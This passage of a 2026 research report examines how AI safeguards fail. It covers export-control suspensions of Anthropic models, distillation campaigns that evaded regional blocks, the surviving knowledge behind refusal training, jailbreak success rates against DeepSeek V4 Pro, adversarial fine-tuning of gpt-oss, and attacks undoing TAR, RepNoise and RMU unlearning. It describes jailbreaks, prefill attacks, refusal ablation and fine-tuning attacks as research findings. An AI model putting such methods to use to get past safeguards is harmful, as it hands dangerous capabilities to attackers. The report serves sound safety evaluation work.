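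The tester can then try to use them, for example by publishing a web page containing a random code word, giving the system the address and asking for the word. A correct answer would prove that the system can reach the web. The web server's log would also record a visit if the system fetched the page, even if the model didn't report what it found. If no visit appears, the model may not have tried, so the tester would still need to check the permissions.

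Anthropic combined the two kinds of check in its run of Humanity's Last Exam, because people discuss the questions and answers online. It blocked known sources of these discussions in both the search tool and the page fetcher. Then it had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read all the transcripts for answers that had come from such a source anyway, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. The second check was necessary because a blocklist covers only the sites its makers thought to include.

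Permissions can provide good evidence that an ability is absent, which repeated prompting cannot. If a computer blocks every outgoing connection, no prompt will make the model on it open a web page. This is stronger evidence than most removal claims have, but it covers only that action on that computer. It doesn't show what knowledge is in the weights or what the same model can do on a customer's machine.

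### An order about nationality

A developer can also remove users' access to the model itself. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US government, which had learned of the Amazon researchers' method for getting past Fable 5's filter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but did not describe the concern in detail. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

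The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. Export controls can also apply within the United States, where giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can legally count as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

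The order named only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The only way to be sure of complying that evening was to switch the models off for everyone. An IP address can suggest where someone is, but not their nationality. The problem was worse on the API, where Anthropic's customer is often a company whose users Anthropic never deals with. Greenberg Traurig warned such companies that a foreign employee might be using the models indirectly, through a sales platform or coding tool that called Claude.

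Anthropic complied but objected in a statement that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to every company, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

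| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A small group of vetted organisations |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks about the other partners |

The US government first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, and only for some organisations. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported the decision on 26 June. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, describes the recipients as "trusted" organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and notes that the government had not explained how it chose them. Restoring this model first fits the order's focus on who could use the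 models, since the government could check a hundred organisations far more easily than the general public.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect them. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to readmit the remaining members of Project Glasswing, including those abroad, although Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, had expected both models to return to their respective users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concludes that the company and the government were roughly where they had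 started, except that Anthropic had promised to cooperate more closely before future releases.

### What the public lost for 19 days

The order was meant to keep a dangerous ability out of foreign hands, but most of the abilities the public lost were harmless. Fable 5's filter already redirected the cybersecurity requests it blocked to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. If Anthropic was right that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, the public lost almost no hacking ability, but it did lose a model that was much better at programming. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, another coding test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

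If Anthropic was wrong and a skilled attacker could get past the filter, the suspension cut off access to the much stronger cyber skills of Mythos 5. The value of the order therefore depended on how well the filter worked, which the government and Anthropic disagreed about.

The vetted organisations lost access to real cyber capabilities, but they should still have had a close substitute in Mythos Preview, since Anthropic announced that its other models would not be affected. Mythos Preview had done nearly as well as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

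A suspension changes who has access to the system S but leaves S itself the same, so under the definition of removal, C(S, B) is unchanged for anyone whose budget still includes access. A tester can easily request the suspended model and see whether the service returns an error. Showing that no route remains takes more work, and as with Grok, one forgotten route is enough to defeat the block. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names and aliases, the rules that route requests between models, fallback settings, and outside vendors that might still pass requests to a suspended model.

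### Blocks by region and identity

Since before the order, Anthropic has refused, for national security reasons, to sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) shows how easily well-funded companies got around this restriction.

They were after Claude's answers, which they could use as training material. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many prompts x₁ to x_N, saves its answers y₁ to y_N, and adjusts the student's weights φ to minimise

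−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; φ),

which makes the teacher's answers as probable as possible for the student. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to do it with Claude to build a competing model. The teacher's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but part of what they can do ends up in φ, and banning the student's developer afterwards does not take it out again.

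According to the February report, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million. The companies used services that resell access to American models and spread the traffic over many accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Individual requests were hard to spot because one prompt asking for careful data analysis looks like any other. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from tens of thousands of similar prompts arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

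The blocks did not stop the practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
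| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Banning accounts did little to stop Alibaba's campaign. Its operators used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic counted 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September total, which covers May to July, is more than 120 million higher. Either most of the traffic came after 5 June, or Anthropic had at first failed to link many of the accounts to Alibaba. In both cases, the block on Chinese companies had failed on a very large scale.

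Some routes don't require the company to have an account. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other services. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to save customers' conversations with American models. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. The regional block was supposed to exclude this customer, who was using Claude without knowing it.

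Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. This makes fraudulent accounts harder to open. But the check covers the person who opened the account, and someone else may be receiving the answers. Stolen access is even harder to detect because it comes with a legitimate customer's identity. In a separate criminal case in the September report, attackers used one stolen AI access key for about three weeks.

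Access rules seem to work better when the developer admits only users it has checked. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are available only to vetted organisations. It may have missed some, but a company seeking access would have had to compromise or impersonate one of a limited number of known customers. Claude Opus was open to anyone who signed up, so Anthropic had to identify the forbidden users among all the others.

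### How much ability the copies gained

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, since it competes with the accused companies and the reports support its case for stricter export controls. A Chinese embassy called similar accusations from the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, account data, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Others have reached similar conclusions. In April, Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists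 the six, and five of them are among the seven that Anthropic accuses.

It is much less certain how much ability the student models gained, because the number of exchanges measures only the effort that went into copying. To measure the gain, a tester would need to compare the scores of two versions of a student model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. A removal claim requires the same comparison with a reference model. The accused companies could test their models this way, but they have no reason to publish the results. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House official said the resulting models "appear to match" American capabilities, which leaves open how closely they do.

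In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve a student model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even if the exchanges contained little about either subject. A student that learns to reason better can apply that to any subject it already knows something about. Anthropic did not publish figures for these experiments, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. But if the finding is right, a student can gain some dangerous ability from answers to harmless questions, even when Anthropic's filter blocks every dangerous one. The student then runs without that filter and has only the safeguards its own developer adds.

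Classifiers did stop one attempt to copy a dangerous skill directly. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect examples of Fable 5 solving hacking problems. Fable 5's cyber safeguards interfered so often that Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its employees judged their safeguards to be weaker. The classifiers protected the skill better than the access rules, which evidently had not kept Zhipu from reaching Fable 5. They did not protect the other company, whose model supplied the solutions instead. Anthropic has also begun to reduce what a copier can learn from an answer, for example by giving users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

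### When the weights are on someone else's computer

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 on the evening the order arrived because the model ran only on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Each use of a hosted model is a new request, which the provider can refuse. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine and sends no request to its developer. The developer can take down the download page, or a court can order it to, but people who already have the file can keep using and copying it. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June could at most have stopped further downloads from official sources.

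Distillation can copy a capability from a hosted model, where the provider can withdraw access, into downloadable weights, where it can't. In its February report, Anthropic warned that if a company distils a hosted model and then publishes the new model's weights, the copied abilities spread beyond any single government's control. In September it reported that Alibaba had used Claude's answers to train several versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic can ban every account that took part, but whatever Qwen learned from Claude will remain in any weights people have downloaded.

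## Refusal training in models whose weights are public

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it is the main safeguard in most open-weight models. Its effects are stored in the weights that people download, unlike a system prompt or a filter.

### What refusal training changes

After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or lets it write its own replies and rewards it for declining. The training also includes ordinary requests, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the objective as

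L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ),

where θ stands for the weights. L_s is the loss on harmful requests, which falls as refusals become more probable. L_c is the loss on harmless requests, which falls as the answers get better.

Neither term penalises dangerous knowledge. A model that knows how to grow a pathogen but declines to explain it does as well on L_s as a model that doesn't know how. L_c even helps preserve some of that knowledge, because answering harmless biology questions requires many of the same facts. The change in the weights can also be small, because each token of a reply depends on the ones before it. Making a few opening words such as "I can't help" more probable can be enough to turn the whole reply into a refusal.

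### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much ability refusal training hides. Working at FAR.AI, they defined the safety gap as

gap = E(safeguards stripped) − E(safeguards intact),

where E is the model's "effective dangerous capability", its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. They knew of no test that pairs realistic weapons questions with expert answers, so they estimated E by multiplying two simpler measurements: accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, and the share of openly harmful requests that the model complies with. For accuracy, they checked which of the four options the model considered most probable, which gives an answer even when the model would have refused. For compliance in biology, they used 283 questions about biological weapons and an automated grader.

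They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on a small dataset or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal. The table shows the biology results for ablation, except for the largest Llama model, which they could only fine-tune. The gaps are calculated from the published figures, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | WMDP accuracy, intact → stripped | Compliance, intact → stripped | Safety gap |
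|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (fine-tuned) | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 65 |

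Stripping the safeguards changed accuracy by at most two points, while compliance rose to between 67% and 100%. Refusal training had therefore suppressed the capability without removing it. Showing this doesn't require a reference model, because a procedure that leaves accuracy unchanged can't have taught the model the facts it is tested on.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger, though the trend is uneven. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model because it refused less to begin with, and the 405B figure comes from a different method. But when they fine-tuned all five Llama sizes on the same 51 harmful examples, E after stripping rose steadily with size: 33, 47, 53, 64 and 68. In the Qwen family, much of the growth in the gap comes from the larger models refusing more often. Qwen 2.5 1.5B complied with 75% of harmful requests before stripping,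 so there was little refusal to remove. Because a small gap can mean that the safeguard was weak, the capability after stripping is a better guide to what an attacker would get.

People can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 50 harmless examples raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 74%, even though many examples in that dataset were refusals. Fine-tuning usually lowered the models' trivia scores by 10 to 30 points, while ablation had almost no effect on them. FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that closed models have the same weakness when customers can fine-tune them, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

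E is a rough measure. A model with no relevant knowledge that never refused would still score about 25, because it would get a quarter of the WMDP questions right by guessing. WMDP is also only a proxy for dangerous questions, and a model may do worse on those. Comparing the scores of the stripped and intact models is more reliable than using either score alone.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Attackers may be able to bypass refusal training without changing the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the stronger open-weight models of 2026, and in April CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May, reports FAR.AI's test of the model's safeguards. The model refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but between 98% and 100% of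 jailbreak attacks succeeded in every domain.

None of the three attacks required machine-learning expertise. The first reused, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. The second gave the model a false account of who the user was and took about 45 minutes to develop. The third supplied the beginning of the model's reply for the model to continue, and took two and a half hours. The last two attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

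For comparison, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimated in July that a universal jailbreak for either of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of prompts in the DeepSeek test, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They describe the answers as highly detailed but don't report that domain experts checked them for accuracy. They also used only DeepSeek's official API and changed no weights, so they tested only elicitation. People who have the weights can use similar prompts and also fine-tune the model, so the result is a conservative estimate of what they could do.

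Later figures on open-weight models come mostly from companies that host them. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, scored DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, Nemotron 3 Ultra 99.5 and Kimi K2.6 100. These scores appear to conflict with FAR.AI's results because Ubicloud used two established methods from a public benchmark, while FAR.AI used whatever worked. Kimi's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against FAR.AI's attacks. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that the August version of the model refused none of 840 security tasks. Defenders do such work too, so the absence of refusals isn't necessarily a failure, but it means that refusal training did nothing to stop this kind of hacking.

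### OpenAI's attack on its own model

FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release, too late for the results to affect the decision to publish the weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the only frontier open-weight model with a published report of hostile fine-tuning before release is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had trained it to refuse, but expected attackers to undo this training and wanted to know how dangerous the model would be afterward.

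Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI attacked the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure budget for computing power, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

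For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web and gave it public question sets, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, along with internal data, some of it made with outside biosecurity specialists. Early experiments had shown that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used OpenAI's o3 model to insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string.

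The researchers compared the results with o3, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and, in biology, with human experts. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
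|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. Someone who tested only the released version could have concluded that the model lacked the ability. On the protocol tests, where refusals were not the obstacle, the model scored below the experts even after targeted training.

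The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Without hints, no model completed any of the longer exercises, which required working through a simulated network. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical when searching source code offline but would be conspicuous on a live system.

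OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and that releasing it would add little to what open-weight models could already do. In biology, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most tests. OpenAI had neither fine-tuned the other open models nor given them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues point out that if each release is judged against the previous one, a series of small steps could together reach a dangerous level.

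The study's main strength is that OpenAI attacked the model with its own best training methods, which few outsiders could match. But its datasets were fairly small and its tools simple, and Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and the researchers did not try putting it back. Attackers' methods will improve while the weights stay the same, so the result is a lower bound on the capability that attackers could eventually draw out of the model.

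### What the reviewers said

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. SecureBio also ran its own tests and found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

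METR (2025) published an account of its review. METR made 17 of the recommendations and was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent ones. The sixth was that OpenAI explain clearly what would lead it to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

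The verdict depended heavily on one test, ProtocolQA. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology evaluations. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, answering that removing the test would leave a major gap. Both positions are reasonable, but without the thresholds an outsider can't tell whether dropping the test would have changed the verdict.

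The review was also narrow. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and it accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It gave the reviewers an early draft, details of the training data and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

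### Training against a simulated attacker

OpenAI assumed that refusals would not survive fine-tuning. Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive it. The best-known early attempt was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed it to keep a model from regaining weapons-related knowledge (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024).

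TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, in this case unlearning, and then makes the safeguard harder to undo. In each round, the developer runs a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, typically 64 steps long, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The developer measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. Over 750 rounds, the weights should move to a place from which attacks make little progress. In simplified notation, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

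λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

L_TR is high when the attack has succeeded, and E averages it over a collection of simulated attacks. L_retain is high when the model has lost harmless abilities, and the two λ values set the balance between these terms. Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects the outcome of 64 further training steps would take a great deal of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to θ.

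The choice of L_TR was crucial. Training the model simply to maximize the attacker's loss made that loss rise sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fall, because the model had learned to block only the beginning of an attack. Rewarding maximum entropy worked better. This trains the model so that, after an attack, its predictions on the forbidden material are spread as evenly as possible over all possible next words. The resistance eventually held for the entire simulated attack.

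They then attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. As in Che and colleagues' tests, TAR held up well but damaged general ability. After the attacks, the TAR model's score on WMDP biology rose only from 28.1% to an average of 35.2%, while the score of a model treated with RMU rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge suppressed. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR's refusal safeguard and 72.5% of the time against one with normal refusal training.

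The average over 26 attacks also overstates TAR's robustness, because C(S, B) depends on the best attack, and TAR was weaker against some attacks than others.

### Small changes to the attack

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the models their developers had released. RepNoise pushes a model's internal activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

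Qi and colleagues made small changes to the original tests rather than inventing a powerful new attack. The original RepNoise test had presented the training examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the examples and repeated the attack with different random seeds. For both defences, trying different seeds was enough to make some attacks succeed. Running the same fine-tuning in another program, slightly changing the training settings, or altering the format of the test questions could also overturn the original results.

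An attacker might vary any of these without thinking about it. The original tests measured resistance to particular runs of particular attacks, and the results did not hold even for very similar ones. Qi and colleagues recommend stating claims the way manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating does not cover longer attacks. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, not thousands. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a standard set of tampering tests, likewise contrasts developers' claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps with outside red-teaming that puts the best resistance at several hundred.

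Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They reviewed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and found two strategies. Some defences, including TAR, are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. Others are meant to ruin the model's general abilities if the fine-tuning succeeds, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All fifteen are designed against a limited attack, such as a short simulated one or one that changes the weights by no more than a set amount. The developer has to set that limit before release, and the attacker can then train for longer.

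Researchers built six of the defences into each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples in three passes. They did this at three learning rates (sizes of the adjustment at each step), for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six protected models ended up almost exactly as harmful as the unprotected one.

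The best result came from a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness low throughout the attack but did not do so for the other models. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. This is a partial success, since an attacker needs a model that both complies with harmful requests and answers them competently. But the attack was simple and did not adapt to the defence, so even these results may be too optimistic.

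Defences against fine-tuning also do not necessarily stop an attacker who does not fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked several protected models with well-known methods that require no further training. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. Kuo and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption behind these defences that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. The model already has much of the knowledge from pretraining, so the attacker only has to extract it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, also argues that testing only resistance to fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

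According to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the largest gains in resistance to tampering have come from leaving dangerous material out of pretraining, the approach taken in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Even with this approach, the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands can give a false impression of safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

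## Unlearning hazardous knowledge: RMU and the attempts to undo it

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge that refusal training leaves in the weights, without the expense of training a new model. The standard example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 with the WMDP benchmark. They argued that unlearning is safer than refusal because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has.

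### How RMU works

Each layer of a model computes activations for every token and passes them to the next layer. To apply RMU, the developer picks one fairly early layer (layer 7 in the small model Zephyr-7B) and fine-tunes the model to spoil that layer's activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. The loss has two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

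L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text

Here h(t) stands for the activations of the model being edited, and h₀(t) for those of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random vector of length one, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number c sets how far the activations have to move along u, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. L_forget is low when every hazardous token produces the same large vector, c·u. L_retain is low when ordinary tokens produce the same activations as before. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

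The hazardous biology text was the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity text came from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model never trained on the questions themselves. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected general biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the hazardous text, because the model could relearn some of the hazardous knowledge from similar text.

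After RMU, the later layers receive almost the same oversized vector from the earlier layers for every hazardous token, which obscures the differences between questions. The model then picks among the four options more or less at random, so its WMDP scores fall close to chance. When asked to write freely about a hazardous subject, it produces gibberish.

The direction of u matters little. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the activations larger. In *Beyond forgetting* (2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues tested a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B. A random direction lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%. A direction associated with truthful answers lowered it to 28.2% and also made the model more truthful on unrelated questions. The direction must stay fixed during training,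 however. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so drawing a new one at every step pulls the activations a different way each time and leaves them roughly where they started.

| Before → after RMU | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 65.0% → 45.0% |
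| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

These results were much better than those of earlier methods. On Zephyr-7B, the best of three competing methods lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. Li and colleagues also tested the edited model on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish, and it did about as badly on those as on the public ones.

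Some damage doesn't show in the overall MMLU score, which averages over 57 subjects. Two of the three models lost all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology, which a nursing student might need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry part of WMDP because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to general ability.

### What the developers checked

Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still in the model after RMU. They trained linear probes to read the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on every layer. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of nonsense tokens that makes a model comply. GCG got the original Yi-34B to comply in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU-treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and seven hours of computing. The GCG test used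 only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

RMU did badly in the third test. Li and colleagues applied it to another small model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned the model on the hazardous cybersecurity text, which restored its score. They reported this in an appendix and wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it edits so little of the model. RMU changes the weights in only three neighbouring layers, so any facts stored in the other layers are still in place.

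The fine-tuning result alone is ambiguous, though, because the attacker's text contained much of the knowledge RMU was supposed to remove. To show that the knowledge had survived, an attack had to recover it without supplying it to the model.

### Ten examples from general biology

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They used 10 samples from the collection of general biology papers, which excludes the hazardous material by design. The model's WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Ten papers on other subjects can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens, so nearly all of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

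They ran the same attacks on two other versions of the model. They had treated one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less probable, and trained the other to refuse questions on the same subjects.

| WMDP biology score (original model: 64.4%) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 general biology samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
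| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
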